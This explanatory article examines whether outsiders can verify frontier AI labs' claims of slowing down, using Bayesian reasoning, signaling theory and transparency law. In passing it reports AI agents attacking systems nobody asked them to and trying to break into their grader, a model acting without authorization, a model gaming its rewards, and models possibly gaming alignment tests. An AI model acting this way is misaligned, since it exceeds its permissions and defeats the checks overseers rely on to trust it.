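# Trust in AI developers: whether outsiders can verify a lab's self-restraint

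## Why a lab's restraint is hard to see from outside

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Labs sometimes say they have held back for the sake of safety by slowing a training run, keeping a new model out of their own research, or deciding not to sell one. This self-restraint is hard to check because nearly everything that would confirm it happens inside the company. Outsiders, or everyone without an employee's view of the lab (the public, regulators, rivals, investors, customers and most evaluators), mostly have to rely on what the lab tells them.

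On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work has time to keep up. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, joined the call the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Amodei had two reasons. The first was that AI models now do a growing share of the work of building the next models (recursive self-improvement), which he believes has sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that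 behaves no better could take over the entire internet.

His plan, which he calls pacing the frontier, has three steps:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's, so that they can check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
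2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and has since begun working with some. Altman promised the same for OpenAI in a reply that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*. Agreement among the labs is legally awkward. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that if competitors promise one another to pause whenever any of them fails a safety test, competition law may treat the promise as a joint restriction of output, but a pause required by law would not breach antitrust rules.

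Amodei states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The promise is therefore to go somewhat slower, which is much harder to observe than a stop. Amodei seems to accept this, since he describes the embedded evaluators as the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

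### Four forms of restraint

A lab can hold back by declining to train a model, training it more slowly, limiting its own use of the model (its internal deployment), or withholding the model from the public.

When a lab declines to train a model, the staff who plan training runs and allocate the machines know about it. Outsiders see no new product, but they would see the same thing if the lab were training the model without announcing it.

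Slower training is even harder to verify. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it has delayed the pretraining of its next model (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The public learned of this because the company's chief executive, Amodei, wrote about it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Even if an inspector had visited Anthropic's data centres in December and found no pretraining run, that would not have shown a delay, because the original schedule exists only in the lab's plans. A run can also slip by six weeks for reasons other than restraint, such as late chips or a failed experiment.

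Limits on internal deployment are visible to employees and to anyone with comparable access. Anthropic, for example, has promised that for the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the pledge in full and finds it absurdly small, comparing it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Even a longer wait would be hard for outsiders to verify, because the lab judges when training has ended, which models advance the frontier, and which research counts as aimed at capabilities. A reading of any of these terms that is generous to the lab could shorten the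 wait to nothing, probably without changing any product's release date.

Of the ways a lab can hold back, the public can see only a withheld release. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, citing safety and security, and gave a few research partners earlier access. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, describe the staged release as an experiment in responsible publication. Anyone could see which versions were available, but outsiders generally can't tell why a lab withholds a model. It may be dangerous, cost too much to run, or not be very good. A withheld release also does not imply restraint at earlier stages, since the lab may be using the model heavily in-house.

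### The information gap

A lab knows what its models can do, how it divides its computing power, and why it made a decision, while outsiders see only its products and statements. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, Gan (2026) starts from the fact that a lab can use the same chips to serve customers, research capabilities, or research safety. Even a complete count of a lab's chips would therefore not show whether capability research had slowed, and a new data centre would not disprove a claim that it had.

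Statements have a different weakness because the lab chooses what to disclose. Anthropic's model cards (the documents that describe a model's tests and limits) and risk reports run to hundreds of pages. Yet Amodei concedes in the September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a passage that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an AI governance study from April, is harsher about the voluntary commitments labs made at the White House in 2023 and later at a summit in Seoul. It argues that labs define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results, and that no institution can compel them to delay or withdraw a model. The study predates the embedded evaluators, who are meant to change part of this arrangement.

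Askell and colleagues point out that measuring the safety of an AI system may be extremely difficult even for people who understand its technical details, so a lab can be sincerely mistaken about whether a model is dangerous. But it almost certainly knows what it has done, such as whether it started a training run in November. Claims about conduct are in this respect easier to check than claims about safety, provided that somebody is allowed to look.

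Outsiders are least likely to learn why a lab held back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and observed that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A leading company may call for a slowdown out of fear, a wish to keep its lead, or both. Amodei answers that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this was true on some occasions but not on others, and adds that circumstances sometimes force a company's hand in ways that are not obvious. From outside, forced restraint looks the same as chosen restraint. Restraint can also be good for business. By Parekh's account, Anthropic's shares, by then on the market, rose about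 8% in early trading on the news of the waiting period. One morning's share price is weak evidence of why the company acted, but the rise is a reason not to assume that every announcement of restraint is a sacrifice.

Labs have good reasons to keep some information private. Askell and colleagues list private data, code tied to a company's own infrastructure, and systems that others could easily misuse, and they regard complete openness as neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. But a lab with something to hide can give the same reasons. For example, even an honest lab asked to prove that it slowed a training run may refuse to hand over its logs because they would reveal its methods to competitors, so outsiders learn almost nothing from such a refusal about whether a lab is honest.

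### Why rivals need to know

The difficulty of seeing a lab's restraint from outside is a problem for regulators and journalists. It is also a direct problem for safety, because other labs are outsiders too, and what labs believe about one another affects how careful they are.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and much-cited paper, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so a less skilled team can win by taking fewer. The winner's precautions determine the chance that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Every team would rather win safely than see a disaster, but it also minds losing, and the paper calls the strength of this feeling enmity. Each team therefore cuts its precautions until a slightly better chance of winning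 is no longer worth the added danger. Because its rivals reason the same way, every team ends up less careful than it would have been alone. More enmity makes the outcome worse, and in most versions of the model, so does having more teams. If skill hardly matters and risk-taking decides the race, the only stable outcome is that no team takes any precautions.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, danger tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. When every team knows every other team's skill, the leader is only as cautious as its lead allows, and it cuts corners when a competitor is close behind. This result concerns information about how capable rivals are, not whether they are holding back. The teams in the model cannot make promises, so there are none to check. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that agreements could stop teams from pushing each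 other into greater risks, and they warn in a footnote that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach. Together, these points favour checks that confirm a lab's restraint while revealing as little as possible about its capabilities.

Askell and colleagues treat safety as a collective action problem: all the labs would be better off if all were careful, but each has reason to cut back on safety if it expects the others to. How a lab acts then depends on five things: how confident it is that others will be careful, how much everyone gains if all are, how much a lab loses by being careful alone, how much it gains by being careless while others are careful, and how bad things get if nobody is careful. Confidence interacts with the other four factors, and a lab may start skimping on safety merely because it expects a competitor to. So even if a lab really is holding back, its rivals will still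 race if it cannot show them its restraint and they assume it is racing too.

Companies decide whether to cooperate based partly on what others reveal about their intentions and actions, and both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves. Askell and colleagues note that this argument applies only where being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which many industries lack. Drug companies also profit from speed, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation and liability make unsafe products expensive. In practice there may also be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it, as with an agreement to go "somewhat slower".

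Anthropic has used the race argument on its own behalf. The company said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else, according to a news article quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay. Amodei also sees an opposing force, a "race to the top" in which labs copy one another's good practices, partly because job candidates ask for them. That force also depends on visibility, because candidates can hardly prefer a lab for a practice that nobody outside can detect.

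Gan's model compares the cost of monitoring a pause with the benefits of cooperating, though for two rival countries rather than companies. Both countries gain if both pause, but each is tempted to advance in secret. The pause is sustainable as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Monitoring has to become more intensive over time because the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could reach the frozen frontier faster every month. In Gan's worked example, cooperation can last until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about month 32, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but they show how whether a pause can happen at all depends partly on verification.

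### Verifiable claims

The question of how a lab could prove its restraint predates the pacing debate. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), a long report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop, starts by observing that dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether anyone followed them. It notes that people who board an aeroplane trust the manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind the product, not because of the company's publicity about safety. One question the report set out to answer was whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practices and not cut corners.

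The report's central idea is the verifiable claim, a statement that could turn out to be false and that people can test with evidence and argument, though not necessarily to the point of certainty. It groups the mechanisms for supplying evidence into three kinds. Institutional mechanisms address people and their incentives through third-party audits, red teams (groups that attack a system to find its flaws), rewards for outsiders who report problems, and the sharing of incidents. Software mechanisms produce evidence about a particular AI system, for instance through audit trails of how a lab built and used it or research into how it arrives at its outputs. Hardware mechanisms concern the chips, and include precise measurement of how much computing power a project used. Embedded evaluators are an institutional mechanism, and they resemble the report's proposal for handling secrecy, which is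 to give a trusted auditor privileged access to what the lab cannot publish.

Brundage and colleagues wrote mainly about properties of AI systems, such as whether a product is secure or protects privacy. A claim of restraint is about how a company behaves over months, and sometimes about what it would have done otherwise, so their verification methods do not always apply. They also caution that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification alone would not make AI development responsible.

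Their definition is still useful for sorting Anthropic's statements. Amodei writes that the company has tried to put caution before speed and prudence before profit, and it is hard to think of a record that would prove him wrong. But a log showing the new model working on its successor on the tenth day would refute the claim about the 14-day wait. Anthropic holds that log, so an outsider can test the claim only if the company lets somebody read it.

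## Stating the claim and weighing the evidence for it

### From a promise to a testable claim

Few statements about restraint are verifiable when a lab first makes them. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown but gave no amount or date. As Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted, the labs have settled on the rather bland term "pacing". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) defines pacing within a company as a series of decisions that put safety before speed when the two conflict. Outsiders cannot count these decisions because only the staff know when such a conflict arose.

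The first step in judging a promise like this is to rewrite it as a sentence that some record could prove false. The sentence has to specify six things:

1. What the lab is limiting. This might be computing power, the number of training runs, in-house use of a model or a release date. A lab that limits only one of these can make up the difference elsewhere. For example, the two-week pause in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to deploy. Pretraining fell outside it, and so did any model that OpenAI meant to keep for itself.
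2. The baseline. "Slower" means slower than some plan, and a lab that never states the plan can call any schedule slow. When OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that the timing of the release had been unclear to begin with.
3. The period, with a first and a last day. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments "for several weeks", and OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold in August with no end date. A lab can end an open-ended pause the next morning without breaking its word.
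4. The exceptions. Safety and security work is exempt from Anthropic's 14-day wait, as Parekh reports. That is reasonable, but one experiment can serve both safety and capabilities, so a lab could relabel its capability research unless the claim lists the exempt projects or caps them.
5. Who decides, both in disputed cases and on changes to the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The company had written the pledge and was free to rewrite it.
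6. The record that would prove a breach, and somebody outside the lab who may read it. Without this, the other five items describe a promise that only the lab can check.

With all six in place, "we are slowing down" might become a commitment like this invented one. From 1 January to 30 June 2027, the lab will use at most 80% of the computing power that its plan of 1 December 2026 set aside for training runs and capability experiments. Safety evaluations and security repairs do not count towards the limit, as long as they use no more than a further 5%. An outside evaluator decides which category a disputed job belongs to. The evaluator has held a copy of the plan since December and may compare it with the job logs of the lab's computing clusters at any time.

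Even with this version, a lab that knows in November that it will make the promise can pad the December plan and then come in 20% under it. An evaluator could look for padding by comparing the plan with earlier ones, but no wording removes the problem completely, because the baseline is always partly a claim about what the lab would otherwise have done.

A testable claim of self-restraint can also be true but describe too little restraint to matter much. Häggström takes the 14-day wait at face value and supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. If the lab keeps its promise each time, the waits add up to 84 days. Evidence that a lab kept its promise therefore doesn't show that the promise was big enough.

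### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

Once the claim is precise, there are two hypotheses: the lab is restrained in the way it says, or it is not. The second step is to ask of each piece of evidence how probable it would be under either hypothesis. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives the effect on belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

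Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 75% gives odds of 3. The numbers below only illustrate which kinds of evidence deserve attention. Nobody has measured them for real labs.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab restrains itself, then learns that it has published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. A restrained lab would very probably publish one, perhaps with probability 0.95. But an unrestrained lab has nearly the same reasons to publish, since customers and regulators expect it, so its probability might be 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the outsider's belief from 50% to about 51%. The absence of a framework would be stronger evidence. Its probability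 is 0.05 for a restrained lab and 0.10 for an unrestrained one, so the ratio is 0.5 and belief falls from 50% to about 33%.

Now suppose an outside auditor looked for breaches of the claim and reported none. The audit would clear a restrained lab 95% of the time, with false alarms in the other 5%, and would miss a real breach 30% of the time. The ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, which raises belief from 50% to about 76%. If the audit missed 60% of breaches, the same result would raise belief only to about 61%. The audit's miss rate therefore matters more to the reader than the clean result itself. A reported breach is stronger evidence than a clean result. With the original figures, its ratio is 0.05/0.70, which lowers belief from 50% to about 7%.

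Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. The framework and the audit together would give about 77%. But ten newspaper reports of the same essay by a chief executive count as one piece of evidence, and two audits that both rely on logs the lab selected are likely to miss the same breaches.

The 50% starting point is a convention, and people have reasons to choose others. In a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That is a reason to start lower when the claimed restraint is expensive and no rival has matched it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that an earlier Anthropic call for a slowdown did not seem genuine. Somebody who starts at 20% and sees the clean audit with the 30% miss rate ends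 at about 44%. Two people can disagree about the lab after seeing the same audit, but if they accept the same miss rate, they should multiply their odds by the same number.

### Costly signals

The framework is such weak evidence of restraint because an unrestrained lab can produce one almost as easily as a restrained one. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, shows when a signal can be stronger evidence. In its example, employers cannot tell productive workers, who are worth a wage of 2, from less productive workers, who are worth 1, but they can see how much education each worker has. Education does not make anyone more productive, and each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement then raises a worker's wage by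 1, so less productive workers will not meet it if it is more than one unit, and productive workers will if it is less than two. Any requirement between one and two units therefore sorts the workers correctly.

Let B be the benefit to a lab of being believed, which may include customers, recruits, gentler regulation and rivals who also slow down. A signal distinguishes a restrained lab from an unrestrained one only if it costs the restrained lab less than B and the unrestrained lab more than B. If B is $100 million, an essay fails this test because both labs can publish one for almost nothing. Publicly burning $200 million also fails, because it would cost more than B for both labs and neither would do it.

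Letting an evaluator read the logs is different because its cost depends on what the logs contain. Suppose it costs any lab $40 million in staff time and risk to its secrets, and an unrestrained lab also stands to lose $300 million if the evaluator finds a breach. With a 70% chance of detection, the unrestrained lab's expected cost is $250 million, and it refuses. If the chance were only 10%, the expected cost would be $70 million and the unrestrained lab would accept, so outsiders would learn nothing from the invitation. In this example, that happens whenever the chance of detection is below 20%.

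The calculation assumes that both labs gain equally from being believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why that may be wrong. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more from being believed than a restrained one does, because it also gets the chance to dominate its rivals later. It will therefore make any upfront sacrifice that a restrained state would make, so rivals cannot use such sacrifices to tell the two apart. Something similar could happen between labs. If a lab's promise persuades its competitors to slow down while it secretly carries on, it gets both goodwill and a longer lead. The analogy is imperfect, since the states in the argument may become too powerful for anyone to punish, while a lab still has to deal with courts and customers.

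Political scientists sort costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) introduced this scheme. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote for the Georgetown University think tank CSET, applies it to AI.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI | Weakness as proof of restraint |
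|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | The penalty may be smaller than the gain from cheating |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Building facilities for testing | An unrestrained lab can pay too |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does | Continuing to account for the use of chips in data centres | An unrestrained lab can pay too, unless the accounts would expose it |
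| Reducible costs | At once, with some of it recovered through later conduct | Investing in models that people can interpret | The recoverable sum may be too small to matter |

One of the report's case studies looks at how companies released large language models. Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and colleagues interpret this delay as an installment cost, which Anthropic paid in lost revenue to show that it would not join a rush to market. (Toner, a co-author, sat on the board of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI at the time.) This reading is plausible, but outsiders could not see how much revenue Anthropic gave up, and a company loses little revenue by launching late if its product is not ready. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about such costs differently from governments,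 and that some signals are unintentional.

A signal may also go out of date. Patell and Guest point out that the standard models give each sender a fixed character, whereas real governments change their leaders and their views, as companies do. When Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge, a board member described the new policy as avoiding "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. Being tied to the mast is close to what tying hands requires. The company may have been sincere when it made the pledge, but an outsider who correctly judged it sincere would still have been wrong to count on the pledge lasting.

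Miles Brundage, who was also the lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, wrote the essay *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* before the US election of November 2024. His standard of proof is that outsiders should be highly confident that a developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe, that its statements about risks and about how its technology is used are complete and accurate, and that it is not planning to harm anyone. If its plans changed, there should be visible signs early enough for others to respond. Brundage considered this a far higher bar than any testing before a model's release had reached. He is still hopeful, because AI depends on inputs that people can track, and because inspectors already visit chemical factories without giving away the owners' trade secrets. But he concedes that a decisive signal may require a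 developer to give up more flexibility than it can accept.

### Innocent look-alikes of restraint

A lab can appear restrained for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a failed training run, a chip shortage or a commercial decision to launch later. Suppose its next model is three months later than expected, and that a restrained lab would be this late with probability 0.9. Suppose also that in an unrestrained lab, a failed run would cause the delay with probability 0.15, a chip shortage with probability 0.10 and a commercial decision with probability 0.20. If these causes are mutually exclusive, the total is 0.45. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a 50% belief that the lab is restrained to 67%. If an industry-wide chip shortage raises the 0.10 to 0.40, the total becomes 0.75, and the same delay raises the belief only to about 55%. Before crediting a lab with restraint, it is therefore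 worth checking whether competitors that made no promise of restraint are also late.

Each possible cause of a delay leaves different evidence inside the lab. A failed run uses computing power, leaves logs and checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model), and is usually followed by a restart. In a chip shortage, delivery records show the shortfall, and the chips the lab already owns run at full capacity. In a commercial delay, the model is finished and often already in use in-house while people argue about its price or the cost of running it. A lab that chose to wait should have machines that are idle or doing other work, and a record from before the delay of the decision and the reason for it. An evaluator with access to all this evidence could usually identify the cause, but the public mostly cannot.

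A lab's own explanation may rule out only some of the alternatives. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic's pretraining delay was proactive and that no safety or security incident had caused it. His statement addresses the suspicion of an accident, but it is less helpful to someone wondering whether chips arrived late, because "proactive" is the claim that person needs to check.

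Other changes at a lab can narrow down the possible explanations. During a security drive that began in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. A chip shortage is unlikely to explain that. But a lab that had found serious security flaws might do the same and still want to go as fast as possible afterwards.

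Sometimes a lab's apparent restraint has more than one reason. OpenAI said in August that stronger security had taken substantial engineering work and delayed its frontier research, and that many jobs involving Astra would stay paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems. The delay came from both a safety decision and an ordinary software migration. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. This probably made the model both safer and a better product, so a lab with no interest in restraint could have done the same. Evidence like this is compatible with good intentions but only weakly supports them.

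### Why silence proves little

If a restrained lab would benefit from being believed, one might expect it to open its records, and conclude that a lab that keeps them closed has something to hide. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed a precise version of this argument, which economists call unravelling, in separate papers in 1981. To apply it to labs, suppose each lab has a true restraint score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally common, and any lab can prove its score for free. If every lab kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 50. Every lab above 50 would then do better by proving its score. The labs still silent would average 25, so those above 25 would come forward too. This would continue until only the very worst labs had no reason to speak, and outsiders could safely assume that any silent lab was among them.

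The argument fails if disclosure is a large burden. Suppose that proving a score is as bad for a lab as losing 30 points of reputation. A lab with a score of 60 would end up with 30 if it disclosed, and it would also get 30 by staying silent, because the silent labs, spread evenly between 0 and 60, average 30. So every lab below 60 stays silent, including some that are fairly restrained. If the burden is equivalent to 50 points or more, no lab discloses, and outsiders learn nothing from a lab's silence.

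Disclosure is a large sacrifice for frontier labs, because the records that would prove their restraint can also reveal their methods. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, labs learn about one another's work mainly from what each publishes, because sharing detailed information privately is so difficult socially and legally. The lab with the best methods therefore has the most to lose by publishing.

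The argument rests on two other doubtful assumptions. The first is that a lab can offer proof outsiders can trust, but a lab's published account of its own training is unverified until someone else has seen the records. The second is that the lab knows its own score, but a lab that is unsure how dangerous its model is may be silent because it has nothing reliable to report.

A lab's silence should therefore lower belief in its restraint only a little. If 70% of restrained labs and 85% of unrestrained ones would keep their training logs private, learning that a lab keeps its logs private lowers a 50% belief to about 45%. But the result depends on how much disclosure would harm the lab, and outsiders can offer less harmful ways to disclose. Besides neutral auditors, Brundage suggests laws that make every company share the same information, so that none is put at a disadvantage by going first.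 A lab that refuses a confidential inspection can't object that its rivals would see everything. If 10% of restrained labs and 60% of unrestrained ones would refuse such an inspection, a refusal lowers a 50% belief to about 14%.

### Whether talk of verification is premature

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the discussion of verification is premature. Cotra supports having outsiders check pacing commitments, and also wants labs to keep slowing down on their own where safety requires it, but argues that outsiders need definite claims to check. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

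The science is also young, with no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training taught it to game them. A good score may be about as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one, which would make its likelihood ratio close to 1. Cotra thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence about the risk and about what companies are doing to manage it. Outside investigators should help produce this evidence as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and looking for inventive ways to test them.

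Much of this is right about claims of safety, but checking a claim about a lab's conduct doesn't require a science of AI risk. A lab could already make such claims in the six-part form, and an evaluator with access to the logs could check them. The vagueness Cotra complains of is the lab's choice in these cases, and outsiders can press the lab to be more specific.

The objection is harder to answer when a promise depends on a measurement of danger. According to Parekh's summary, one of the principles Amodei proposes for legislation would block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities have grown without matching gains in safety and security. An evaluator can confirm that a lab ran the required tests and acted on the results. But if the tests cannot tell a safe model from one that has learned to pass them, a lab could comply in full and still train something dangerous. The same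 weakness affects any promise to pause "if necessary". A fixed limit on computing power avoids this weakness, but it slows harmless and dangerous work alike.

Cotra's remedy is for investigators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that readers have to trust them not to lie but do not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. This would also help readers calculate how much an audit should change their beliefs. The 30% miss rate in the audit example was invented, and readers can estimate the rate for a real audit only if they know what the auditors looked at, how they searched and what the lab kept from them. METR's report on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and the code.

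## What labs publish about themselves

Labs write most of what outsiders read about them. They mainly publish safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports, incident reports and figures on their own use of AI. Readers can learn about a lab's restraint from only some of these.

### What each document can show

A lab writes its promises into a safety framework, which no outsider has to approve. By comparing versions, outsiders can see when a lab has loosened a limit, as Anthropic did with its pledge to stop training. They cannot tell from the framework alone whether the lab kept to the limit while it was in force.

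System cards, a newer name for model cards, normally appear when a lab releases a model, so they are least useful for models that a lab holds back. They cover test results at length but seldom give the training schedule or the amount of computing power used, which outsiders would need to check a claim of slower training. Outside evaluators often contribute a passage, which adds an independent opinion but can rest largely on the lab's own evidence. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR had access to the model for ten business days but relied mostly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

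A risk report is a lab's written argument about how dangerous its current models and practices are. It can cover models the public has never seen. Anthropic's August 2026 report discussed an internal "Model 2", apparently more powerful than the company's best released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not plan to release the model but was not slowing development broadly. Without the report, outsiders would probably not have known that the model existed.

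The checks on that report were uneven. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, could have requested an outside review but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic let METR review two sections. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the section on models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

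Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the section, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude's review first disclosed its conflict of interest. It called the section largely faithful but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment. A company's product is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but the criticisms are better evidence than the praise because Anthropic published them and called them fair.

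A lab can report only the incidents it has noticed. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had not spotted it earlier. Anyone counting Anthropic's incident reports during those months would have missed it. A short list of incidents may mean that a lab is careful, monitors poorly or doesn't disclose what it finds, and outsiders can't tell which from the list alone.

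Figures on a lab's internal use of AI come closest to showing how fast it is moving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing three measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the lab divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these numbers to shift if labs agree to slow down, and plans to have embedded evaluators monitor them. For now, Anthropic both defines and computes them. They are also too coarse to verify some promises. For example, the monthly share of code written by all Claude models together would look much the same whether or not Anthropic had kept its newest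 model out of capability research for 14 days.

### What the law requires

Until 2025, publishing any of this was voluntary. Three laws now matter most: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, amended after passage to follow California's closely; and the European Union's AI Act. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the European law's duties on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

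| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| For the public | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where the risk calls for them |
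| For authorities only | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents; under the Code, the full framework and model reports |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

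SB 53 comes closest to enforcing restraint. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must follow their framework as well as publish it. If a lab promised a 14-day wait in its framework and then broke that promise, California's attorney general could sue, but the same promise in a chief executive's essay creates no duty to comply under the law. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

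The law has two weaknesses as a check on promises. First, a lab that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop a promised 14-day wait and the public might not find out until the 14 days had passed. Second, the penalty is small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and the largest labs earn many times more. A lab tempted to cheat, as in the earlier example of costly signals, would worry far more about losing $300 million in goodwill than about the fine.

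SB 53 partly covers unreleased models. A lab's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The lab must also send summaries of its assessments of that risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, and the lab has to publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys that model to others. Labs may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

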